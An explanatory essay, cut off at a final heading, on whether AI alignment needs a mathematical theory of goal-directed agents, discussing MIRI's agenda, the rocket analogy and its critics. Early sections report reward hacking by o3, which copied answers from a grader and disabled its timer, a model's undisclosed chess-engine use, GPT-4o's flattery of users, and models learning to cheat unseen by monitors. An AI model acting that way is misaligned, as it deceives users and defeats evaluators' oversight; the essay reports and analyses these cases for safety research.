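# Does AI Alignment Need a Mathematical Theory of Goal-Directed Systems?

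## The alignment problem and the proposal for a mathematical theory of agents

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. It differs from making the system capable, because a system can be very good at achieving results they did not intend. Some researchers think that aligning powerful AI reliably will require a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Others doubt that such a theory exists, that it would apply to AI as companies now build it, or that researchers would find it in time.

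The literature calls such systems agents. An agent, or goal-directed system, is one whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it picks actions for their effect on some outcome. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program picks moves to win will predict its moves better than someone who knows only which chip it runs on.

### A high score and a missed intention

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of misalignment. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out software and research tasks on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A grading program would check the kernel's output against a known correct answer and time the kernel. o3's code searched the running grading program for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and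 returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish. The kernel therefore appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

This result scores about as well as possible on both things the grader measured. But the user wanted a kernel that computes quickly and did not get one, because this kernel is fast only when it can copy a finished answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how someone measures success.

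Misunderstanding the user does not explain o3's cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as help for scientists. In an older case, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent in a boat game that collected reward at the expense of other measures of success, but METR points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. METR caught o3 cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, though on one task from another set it eventually cheated in every run.

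It is hard to tell how far models have improved since. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess under a prompt that presented the game as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and engine use fell to 0 of 5 games. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, which seems fair, because a model that OpenAI trained to use tools might well count them as part of its ability. Still, somebody had to notice the gap in the prompt before writing a definition to fill it, and alignment has to cover the gaps that nobody has noticed.

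*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had cautioned in 2025 that a drop in observed cheating may not mean that models cheat less. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the observed rate can fall either because the model stops cheating or because it learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

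### Expected utility

Researchers who want to define goal pursuit precisely usually start from expected utility. In this framework, an agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility). For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, then adds up the products. It chooses the action with the highest total.

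Suppose a pizza-delivery drone has two routes. The short one crosses a motorway, with a 90 per cent chance of delivering a hot pizza, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of crashing into traffic, worth −100. The long one is safe and always delivers a lukewarm pizza, worth 4.

Short route: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

Long route: 1 × 4 = 4

So the drone should take the long route. In general, for an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*,

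EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(*o*) is its utility.

A drone that follows this rule flawlessly can still be dangerous. If its designer forgot about crashes and gave them a utility of 0, the short route scores 9 and the drone chooses it. If the utilities are right but the drone wrongly puts the chance of a crash at 1 per cent, the short route scores 8.9 and the drone still chooses it. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) makes the same point in *Math for AI safety* with a pizza drone that has a perfectly friendly goal but a map that labels a highway as the delivery address.

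The utilities in the example are based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are never circular, do not flip abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one in the same proportion. Then there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

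The theorem describes an agent's choices without specifying the mechanism that produces them. An agent can behave as if it maximised expected utility without containing a table of utilities, so the idea could apply to present-day AI systems even if they have no such table.

### How developers train today's models

Nobody writes the goals of a modern AI model into its code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In its account of training, developers show the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

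In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The algorithm then changes the weights to lower the model's average surprise. Levine defines surprise as −log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the surprise is 1 if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, and 3 if the probability was 1/8.

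Pre-training produces a model that continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, using training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced outputs with a high score, or reward. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that an answer is correct. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and plan over many steps.

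The reward is the nearest thing in this process to a utility function, but it is a number that the training algorithm uses to change weights, not the model's goal. Levine notes that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward in use, especially where the setting differs from training. In METR's case, o3 cheated even though it received no reward for its scores on the tests. METR interprets this as a habit that was rewarded during training and carried over to a similar setting.

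Ordinary users have run into the same difficulty. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward. The flattery came from a change in how responses were scored, not from an instruction to flatter people, and OpenAI discovered it afterwards.

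### The proposal and MIRI's agenda

The proposal is to find definitions and theorems that hold for any powerful goal-directed system, however it is built, and then use them to design real systems or judge existing ones. In a current version of the proposal, Levine says mathematicians should look for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to establish that it has none. Levine would also like a theory that predicts, from how developers trained a system, what it will in effect try to maximise.

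Imprecise definitions do harm even in AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Levine gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and instead measure the time people spend on the platform. Content that leaves a user angry or addicted can then score well because it holds attention.

The organisation most closely tied to the proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 its research centred on agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general,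 for use in alignment.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's technical agenda as three challenges:

1. How can people create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it?
2. How can they formally specify beneficial goals?
3. How can they ensure that the agent cooperates while they improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes?

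Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition requires more than carrying out what developers or users intend, since people can intend harm.

Most of the agenda's open problems fall under reliable pursuit of a goal, which Soares and Fallenstein headed "highly reliable agent designs". The abbreviation HRAD became a common name for MIRI's part of agent foundations. The heading covers four topics. Work on realistic world-models is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Decision theory is about what makes an action the best one available, which is not trivial when the agent is a deterministic program that will take only one of the actions it compares. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. For example,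 a person may know every part of an elaborate machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is about how an agent can have grounds to trust a successor smarter than itself when it cannot predict everything the successor would do.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing a system would not be enough. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant parts would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of any system that might find far stranger solutions. It would cover exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why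 this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the first could begin at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to search, but a programmer who knows the ideal can say what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal solution of this kind for general intelligence. In 2018 Yudkowsky compared the alignment problem to trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

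Supporters differ in how much theory they want. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four cases for the research. The least ambitious is that it yields some useful insights along the way. The next is deconfusion, which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason with, whether or not the work produces a finished theory. The two most ambitious cases call for a theory precise enough that people can build further theories and designs on it without its errors overwhelming them.

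Those two cases differ in what the precise theory is for. Building a safe agent from the ground up requires a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced AI system to a satisfactory degree, while predicting whatever system a company happens to produce requires a theory that lets them do so for every AI system. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for universal prediction, although some critics seem to attribute that argument to them. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, defends it.

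### Three separate questions

Disputes about this programme often conflate three questions: whether such a theory is possible, whether alignment needs it, and whether it is worth working on now. The answers are largely independent. A theory might be possible but unnecessary, because some other method aligns AI well enough. It might be necessary but impossible, which would be a reason not to build the systems at all. Or it might be both possible and necessary, but so far off that researchers would do more good working on something else.

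Soares and Fallenstein were firmest in arguing that theoretical work was needed. They thought that aligned smarter-than-human systems have theoretical prerequisites that misaligned ones lack, so ordinary progress in AI could produce dangerous, misaligned systems first. Progress on the problems they described seemed possible to them, but they were less sure that anyone could fully solve them. They also granted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but judged the risk of making no preparations to be substantially larger.

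The critics Rice and Manheim survey object for different reasons. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denies that MIRI's theories will ever be precise enough to build on. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a complete theory would help much, because applying it to a practical system might require too much computation. Evidence that a precise theory exists would answer Shah's objection but not Dewey's.

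Wei Dai has argued that research on decision theory helps people understand how AI could fail, but gave it up, partly because of concern that it might advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety. MIRI still holds that humanity understands far too little to align smarter-than-human AI, but it now thinks researchers are very unlikely to close the gap in time and has made policy and public communication its priority.

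## The rocket analogy and where it holds

People now associate agent foundations with an analogy to rocketry rather than chess. The analogy responds to a common complaint that the field's problems seem unrelated to the AI systems that companies build.

### Beth and Alfonso

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes and crude rockets but no calculus or Newton's laws. People there believe that the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alfonso is a sceptic who wants to know what her institute is for.

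In the fictional dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Alfonso has read that somebody might use spaceplanes to attack cities, or that evil spirits might possess them. Beth worries instead that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there, whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches it, and that nobody knows what path would work. She calls this the "rocket alignment problem".

Alfonso would aim the rocket at the Moon and let the pilot adjust on the way. Beth suspects, correctly, that steering fins stop working once a rocket is high enough, because they work by pushing against air. Alfonso then suggests aiming ahead of the Moon, at the spot where it will be when the rocket arrives. Beth's institute considered that early on and is fairly sure it fails too. When she asks him to sketch the rocket's path, Alfonso says only that it goes from the Earth to the Moon.

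Beth's work looks odd to Alfonso. She wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, always returning to its starting point, on an Earth that is a perfect sphere without air. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem. Alfonso points out that nobody will fire a real spaceplane from a cannon. Beth agrees, but she argues that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that no one can solve it. Gunners have also used mathematics for cannons since the sixteenth century, whereas a rocket with varying thrust in real wind is so complicated that Beth cannot even prove it won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square.

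Another of the institute's projects, which Beth calls "logical undiscreteness", is about adding up lots of tiny arrows. She can describe a rocket's changing acceleration but doesn't know how to get from there to its position, a problem that integral calculus solves. Alfonso mistakes this for a worry that a future pilot won't be able to add the arrows fast enough to correct course.

Alfonso also complains that mathematics cannot guarantee anything about real rockets, and Beth again agrees. She is trying to get the chance of success above roughly zero, not to raise it from 99 per cent to 100. If she could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a vacuum, engineers might add steering jets to handle what the proof leaves out. She also wants people to state ideas exactly enough that someone else can show them to be wrong, because otherwise a designer with an enormous flowchart of gears and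 rudders can answer any objection with "my rocket won't do that".

Most parts of the story have a counterpart in AI:

| In the dialogue | In AI |
|---|---|
| A more powerful rocket | A more capable AI system |
| Evil spirits | AI that turns malicious, as in many news stories |
| Fins that cope with wind | Safety engineering on existing systems |
| Pointing the nose at the Moon | Giving a system a goal or reward that looks right |
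| A cannonball on an airless, spherical Earth | An ideal agent, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power |
| "Tiling positions" | "Tiling agents", which build successors that keep their goals |
| "Logical undiscreteness", the missing calculus | The missing account of logical uncertainty |
| Choosing a crater to land in | Choosing which goals an AI system should have |

Among these pairs, calculus and logical uncertainty match well, because in both cases the existing theory assumes away what needs describing. Beth's tools treat rockets as moving in straight lines, and the usual theory of rational choice treats agents as knowing every logical consequence of what they know. The tiling pair is a looser match. A rocket can reach the Moon without ever returning to its starting point, so the orbiting cannonball is only an exercise. But if an aligned AI system builds a more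 capable successor, the successor does have to keep the original's goals. The AI problem may therefore be part of the actual task, a difference that is easy to miss when both problems are called "tiling".

### What the cannonball settles

Newton considered Beth's problem himself, with an imaginary cannon on top of a very high mountain. Suppose the ball leaves horizontally at speed v. In a short time t, gravity pulls it down by ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the same time the ball travels a distance vt, and over that distance the surface of a sphere of radius R curves away beneath it by about (vt)²/2R. If the two amounts are equal, the ball keeps falling but never gets any closer to the ground:

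½gt² = (vt)²/2R, so v = √(gR).

With g = 9.81 m/s² and R = 6,371 km, v comes to about 7.9 km/s. At that speed the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and over 7.9 km the Earth curves away by 4.9 metres. The ball returns to its starting point after 84 minutes. To escape the Earth's gravity, it needs enough kinetic energy to keep climbing without falling back, which gives v = √(2gR), or about 11.2 km/s.

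The calculation shows that an object can, in principle, stay up indefinitely with no engine and nothing to hold it, if it moves sideways fast enough. This is far from obvious, because everything people throw comes down, and it means that a rocket reaches orbit mostly by gaining sideways speed. The set-up is unrealistic, since no cannon fires at anything like 7.9 km/s and real air would destroy the ball. But the figure is close to the speed of real satellites, which travel at about 7.8 km/s when they are 200 km above the ground. The calculation leaves out the extra effort of climbing through air against gravity, which raises the total a real launcher must supply to between 9 and 10 km/s.

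Newton could check his theory of gravity against an orbit that already existed, the Moon's. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81/3,600, or 0.0027 m/s². The size and period of its orbit give the same number.

The same theory shows why Alfonso's second plan fails. Suppose a rocket leaves the Earth at 11.2 km/s, aimed ahead of the Moon. Someone who assumes that it keeps that speed will expect it to cover the 384,400 km in about 9.5 hours, during which the Moon moves some 35,000 km, and will aim that far ahead. In fact the Earth's gravity slows the rocket all the way. At a distance r from the Earth's centre its speed is 11.2 × √(R/r) km/s, which is only 1.4 km/s by the time it reaches the Moon's orbit. To find how long the trip takes, one has to add up the time spent on every tiny stretch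 of the path, each at a different speed:

t = ∫ dr / v(r) ≈ 49 hours.

By then the Moon has moved roughly another 146,000 km. (This ignores the Moon's own gravity and the Earth's rotation.)

A pilot's clumsiness is a smaller problem than a wrong theory. On a straight line to the Moon, an aiming error of one degree produces a miss of 384,400 km × tan 1°, or about 6,700 km. That is nearly four times the Moon's radius, still a clear miss, but a pilot with perfect aim and the wrong theory misses by more than twenty times as much. The part of Beth's case that these figures support best is that greater care and better instruments don't help much if the plan rests on a wrong idea of how things move.

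Alfonso has one good reply that Yudkowsky doesn't give him. A crude rule for reaching the Moon from a low orbit is to accelerate forwards as the Moon rises over the horizon. The trip that uses the least fuel takes about five days, during which the Moon moves about 66 degrees, so the engine should fire when the Moon is about 114 degrees ahead of the ship. For a ship orbiting 200 km up in the Moon's plane, the Moon is about 104 degrees ahead when it rises. Pilots with plenty of fuel and spare rockets might well discover this rule by accident and use it for years without knowing why it worked.

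### Soares's earlier version

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had made the rocket comparison before the dialogue, in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2016). The essay separates four jobs that Alfonso tends to conflate. Engineers have to get the rocket off the ground, which corresponds to making AI more capable. Safety engineers choose materials that survive the launch and design escape systems for the crew. Somebody has to pick a landing site, which Soares calls target selection. Alignment is the remaining job of working out a path from the Earth to the chosen site.

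Soares argues that a civilisation could do well at the first job and be stuck on the last. With enough persistence, it might reach space by trial and error and only then discover that it didn't know how to get to a particular destination. People on a planet under permanent cloud might fully understand how things move on the ground without knowing that the same laws hold in space.

The essay also explains why anyone worried about dangerous AI would study logical uncertainty, even though an AI system that reasons badly about mathematics sounds useless rather than unsafe. Soares is concerned about the people designing AI systems, and doesn't expect some particular system to cause a disaster by mishandling logical uncertainty. Just as rocket designers without calculus would be wrong about which path leads to the Moon, AI designers without a theory that covers agents with limited computing power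 cannot justifiably conclude that a system they have built is aligned.

In a footnote, Soares grants that calculus is useful for building engines as well as for plotting paths, and that a theory of logical uncertainty might also make AI more capable. This makes the distinction between propulsion and steering less clear. A similar worry helped persuade Wei Dai to stop working on decision theory.

Soares proposes a first benchmark for alignment research, which is whether researchers could program an incredibly powerful computer to reliably achieve some simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. The computer would have internet access, an automated factory and large sums of money. Researchers who could do this would have completed a large share of the work. Soares thinks that learning to steer a rocket confidently in any chosen direction is harder than then steering it to a specific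 place on the Moon.

The benchmark puzzled several readers who commented under *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. One was surprised because a machine that turns everything into a single product is a standard example of AI disaster. A defender of MIRI replied that its researchers think only a small minority of the possible disasters involve a system reliably pursuing a known but inhuman goal. Many more things can go wrong before anyone can build such a system. For example, people might not understand how a system represents its goals, or the system might stop being safe after it modifies itself.

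Another reader objected that programmers already get computers to pursue goals by fixed methods. Google Maps finds the shortest route between two places, and it will not hack into construction equipment to build a bridge that shortens the route. This is a fair description of route planners, but Soares's problem is different. His computer has money, a factory and internet access so that it can find its own methods, and it is hard to steer because it chooses among methods that nobody listed in advance.

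### What the story takes for granted

Readers of either version know about Newton, so whenever Alfonso doubts that cannonballs are relevant, they already know he is wrong. Nobody has that hindsight about AI. Soares admits that although it is easy to say now that early rocket researchers should have invented calculus and studied gravity, they could also have studied the aether or Aristotle's physics, and it might not have been clear at the time which programmes were hopeless. Beth similarly admits that her orbiting cannonball might reveal something fundamental, "or maybe not".

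Defenders of the dialogue say it was meant to describe what MIRI believes, so that readers could at least consider that AI might be in the same position as the fictional rockets, and not to prove that it is. Some readers say it did this for them. They had assumed that MIRI studied decision theory puzzles because it expected AI systems to fail on those particular puzzles, and they now understood the puzzles as symptoms of a missing theory. The analogy left others less convinced, partly because Alfonso seems much less competent than a real engineer.

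A critic might argue that the spaceplanes should fly first. If pilots in orbit then found that heading straight for the Moon didn't work, a team of mathematicians could develop a rough theory before the next launch. Defenders reply that basic research can't be scheduled that way. The history of astronomy gives them some support, since 78 years passed between Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion in 1609 and Newton's *Principia* in 1687. However, nobody in the seventeenth century was funding a Moon landing, which might have sped up the work.

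Alfonso's plan to build rockets and learn from the failures depends on there being a next launch. The plan would be reasonable if Beth's subject were rockets, since one that misses the Moon is just an expensive loss. But in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that with powerful AI, "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The dialogue leaves out this crucial part of MIRI's view, and Beth never explains why anyone should have the theory before the launches begin.

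Yudkowsky tried to add the missing part in April 2023, after SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded on its first full test flight. He wrote that someone whose most powerful rocket does not reach orbit and land safely the first time is not qualified to run a company building AGI (AI that can match people at nearly any mental task), and that no other human is either. Many readers took this as an unfair attack on SpaceX, which had good reason to risk losing an uncrewed rocket. Yudkowsky meant that a species able to get superintelligence right on the first try would also get easier things, such as Starship, right on the first try.

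That inference is weak even for rockets. SpaceX was not doing everything it could to avoid an explosion, so the explosion is little evidence of what its engineers could have managed if they had needed to. The relevant figure is how much more a first-time success would have cost. If it is 10 per cent more, a careful society could pay it, but if it is ten times as much, the problem becomes political as well as technical. It is also wrong to infer that engineers cannot experiment because they cannot try again after a failure. Even with only one launch, they can test engines, materials and smaller rockets beforehand.

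### The target and the controls

A rocket's target is unusually clear. Everyone can see the Moon, astronomers can predict where it will be, and people will agree on whether the rocket landed on it. The intentions of developers or users are much harder to define, as Levine's content recommender shows. Soares deals with this by treating the choice of target as a separate job. That separation is easy in rocketry because the coordinates of a chosen crater are easy to write down, but in AI, putting the chosen goal into a form that the system will actually pursue may be most of the difficulty.

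Rockets also have obvious controls. A navigator decides when to fire the engine, in which direction and for how long, and can use celestial mechanics to calculate those settings from the desired path. A theory of agents has no obvious equivalent. An advanced system's behaviour would depend on how it makes decisions, on its goals, and on what it perceives, which may be much more than its makers can perceive. A perfect account of its decision-making would not specify its goals or what it perceives.

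Beth could reasonably answer that she doesn't expect to predict every gust of wind either, and that a theory can rule out bad plans without predicting everything.

Still, a working theory of agents might leave much of the job of aiming an AI system undone, whereas celestial mechanics is nearly enough to aim a rocket. Dewey similarly doubts whether even a complete theory would help.

### What the history of rocketry adds

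In real history, unlike in the dialogue, the theory for aiming a Moon rocket existed before anyone could build one. Gunpowder rockets are centuries older than Newton, as a commenter on Soares's essay pointed out, but nobody could send one to the Moon, or even make it a really effective weapon, until people had calculus, celestial mechanics and a great deal else. Newton published the *Principia* 270 years before the first satellite.

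In this respect, AI looks more like the fictional world than rocketry did. Developers have trained very capable systems without a theory that predicts what those systems will pursue. This makes Soares's picture of people building powerful systems before they understand them less far-fetched for AI than for rockets, though it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

The same commenter made a common criticism when they compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V by studying fire arrows. The reply was that MIRI is more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which is difficult but much easier than designing safety features for a rocket centuries before it is built. This is a good reply because gravity acts on fire arrows and the Saturn V in the same way, so work on gravity would have stayed useful. But the two sides disagree about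 whether simple agents and powerful AI have anything like gravity in common.

The first Moon rockets failed even though the theory behind them was right. In 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union tried seven times to reach the Moon with uncrewed probes, and all seven attempts failed. In January 1959, the Soviet probe Luna 1 missed by about 6,000 km because its upper stage burned for the wrong length of time. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September. The first six probes in the American Ranger programme also failed, between 1961 and 1964.

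Later missions to Mars failed for equally mundane reasons. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a confusion between metric and English units meant that the spacecraft "wasn't where the navigators thought it was", as Smithsonian Magazine's *Hang a Right at Jupiter* puts it. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, days before it was due to enter orbit. According to The Space Review, the consensus is that its propulsion system failed. *Mishaps in Space* adds that the probe used technology designed for Earth satellites, and that its braking hardware was not suited to months of coasting through deep space. This gives Beth some support, since equipment that worked close to home failed in a new environment. But the remedy was better hardware, which no advance in celestial mechanics would have supplied.

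Alfonso's idea of steering along the way was also partly right. Apollo 11 corrected its course on the way to the Moon with an engine burn of about three seconds. Ground crews sometimes repair faults from millions of miles away, though Smithsonian Magazine's *When Spacecraft Misbehave* notes that their ingenuity has not always saved the mission. Navigators can make course corrections as small as Apollo 11's because they have already calculated the path the ship should be on. Alfonso was wrong mainly in thinking that steering could replace theory.

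In one extended version of the analogy, someone tries to reach the Moon at different dates. In 1400 they would have lacked nearly everything, including any systematic way of doing science. In 1800 they would have had Newton's laws and might have guessed that chemistry and materials would matter, without knowing which chemistry or materials. By 1930 much of the groundwork existed, but chemists still had to find fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to blow up on the launch pad, and some people lost fingers in the experiments. Telling early researchers on liquefied gases to drop their work and concentrate on the Moon would have done harm, because rockets later burned their fuel with liquid oxygen.

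In this version, theory is one necessary ingredient among many, which is probably the fairest reading of the history. It offers little guidance about AI because nobody can yet say which lines of AI research will prove useful, as liquid oxygen did, and which will be dropped, like the fuels that chemists abandoned.

The failed launches are also awkward for supporters of agent foundations because engineers who had an excellent theory still needed many attempts. If alignment is like rocketry, but the first serious failure is also the last, a theory of agents would not be enough to make building the systems safe. Taken that far, the analogy supports MIRI's present emphasis on policy more than its old research agenda.

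### Do mistakes make a rocket harder to steer?

In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky used rockets for a different purpose, to discuss what would follow if his pessimism about AI rested on a mistake. He said that someone building a first rocket is bound to be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel" and steer much more easily than expected.

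Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replied that Yudkowsky is like an outside commentator who says the rocket is doomed, not the engineer who says it will work. If the engineer has made a mistake, the rocket's chances go down, but if the commentator has made one, they go up. More generally, a person whose arguments all point to one conclusion should become less confident of it on learning that one of the arguments is wrong.

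Defenders of Yudkowsky's remark read it as a claim that engineers seldom solve a hard technical problem by accident, without noticing that they have done so. It would have been strange, for instance, if Edison had given no thought to the light bulb's filament and picked tungsten by luck, and in fact manufacturers took decades to adopt tungsten. The critics answer that people who list problems in advance often overlook solutions. Someone might predict that the heat of re-entry will destroy any spacecraft because they haven't considered that engineers could invent better heat-resistant tiles.

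Pope has the stronger argument here. Most random changes to a working design make it worse, so Yudkowsky's remark is a sensible warning to an optimist with a detailed plan, and Pope accepts it as such. But it does not apply to a list of reasons why other people's plans will fail. The rocket analogy cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether the experience that counts is that of people who have made AI systems capable or that of people who have thought longest about making them do what we want.

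Pope also doubts that rockets are a useful comparison for machine learning. Swapping neighbouring layers in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, does little damage to its performance, while swapping a rocket's fuel tank with a fin would be disastrous. Researchers can record how a model's weights change when they train it on a task, then add or subtract those changes to make another copy better or worse at the task. They can also double a model's size without adjusting anything else and it will usually still train well, whereas a rocket may explode if only its fuel tank is doubled in size.

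One reply is that rockets also have many modular parts, and that truly random changes would ruin a neural network too. A more serious problem is that most of Pope's examples concern how well a model performs, which in Soares's terms is propulsion. o3's cheating in METR's tests shows that a model can perform well and still not do what its users intend. Pope could fairly respond that developers also shape a model's behaviour by training, so the same tolerance for error might extend to its values. The evidence so far is mixed. A change in scoring made GPT-4o flatter users, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

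### What an analogy can establish

Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where people go wrong if they rely too heavily on intuitions about bouncing balls and water waves. That warning applies to every comparison in this debate, including Pope's own suggestion that raising children is a better guide to instilling values than computer security is.

An analogy can still refute a general claim by providing a counterexample. Alfonso's complaint in the dialogue depends on the claim that mathematics about objects nobody will ever build cannot help anyone build something real, and Newton's cannonball is a counterexample. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss work on ideal agents merely because real AI systems are not ideal.

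But Beth is right because of how gravity works. A few simple laws cover everything from cannonballs to moons, and people who don't know those laws make errors too large for skill to correct. If Beth had studied the aether instead, she could have given Alfonso nearly all the same answers and been wrong. Reaching her conclusion about AI therefore requires separate reasons to think that agents obey laws of that kind and that alignment will fail if we don't know them.

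## The argument that theory is needed, premise by premise

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy tried to write down MIRI's reasons without the rockets. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours on more detailed versions of the case, and found them neither very persuasive nor close to what MIRI seemed to believe. The simpler version he fell back on has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and many plausible systems will at some point become so capable that people can no longer intervene.
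2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers without such an account will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the way to avoid one is to get the account first.

The argument is mainly about errors nobody has thought of yet, so none of its steps mentions a particular failure. Dewey saw it as a case for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted and can help engineers state guarantees and design better tests. He agreed that some AI systems will pass a point of no return and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave mature HRAD research only about a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly, partly because he thought teaching AI systems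 to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

### Soares's corrections

Nate Soares replied that this was a decent summary but reworded the claim about minor mistakes. In his version, designers can make many mistakes early on that look small but leave the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording the text's length at the start. If a program copies a 20-letter name into a space meant for 10 characters, and the programmer hasn't added a check, it copies everything through the zero. This overwrites the next 11 characters of memory, which may hold something important. Decades later, the format is still a major source of security holes.

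C's string format became very hard to change once a great deal of software depended on it, which shows why MIRI wanted theory early. But the format didn't cause a catastrophe, and programmers have been patching the holes ever since. A mistake like this becomes catastrophic only if people lose the ability to patch it, so Soares's version of the argument depends heavily on the claim that they will lose it.

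Soares also expected most seriously flawed designs to fail harmlessly. He did not think AGI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working. Another likely result was misalignment so obvious that developers would know not to deploy it. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it couldn't build AGI at all or that it could see its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

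In Dewey's reconstruction, theory protects a team from a disaster it doesn't foresee. Soares thinks theory would also help a team that knows it is stuck, before that team or a less careful competitor gives up waiting and deploys a system anyway.

Dewey asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. Soares said MIRI expected certain kinds of failure, such as objectives that match the intended ones only while a system is weak, or systems with an incentive to mislead their programmers. But he didn't pair each research problem with a failure. He expected a basic understanding of topics like counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if an agent acted differently) to help with many of them.

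### Only one attempt

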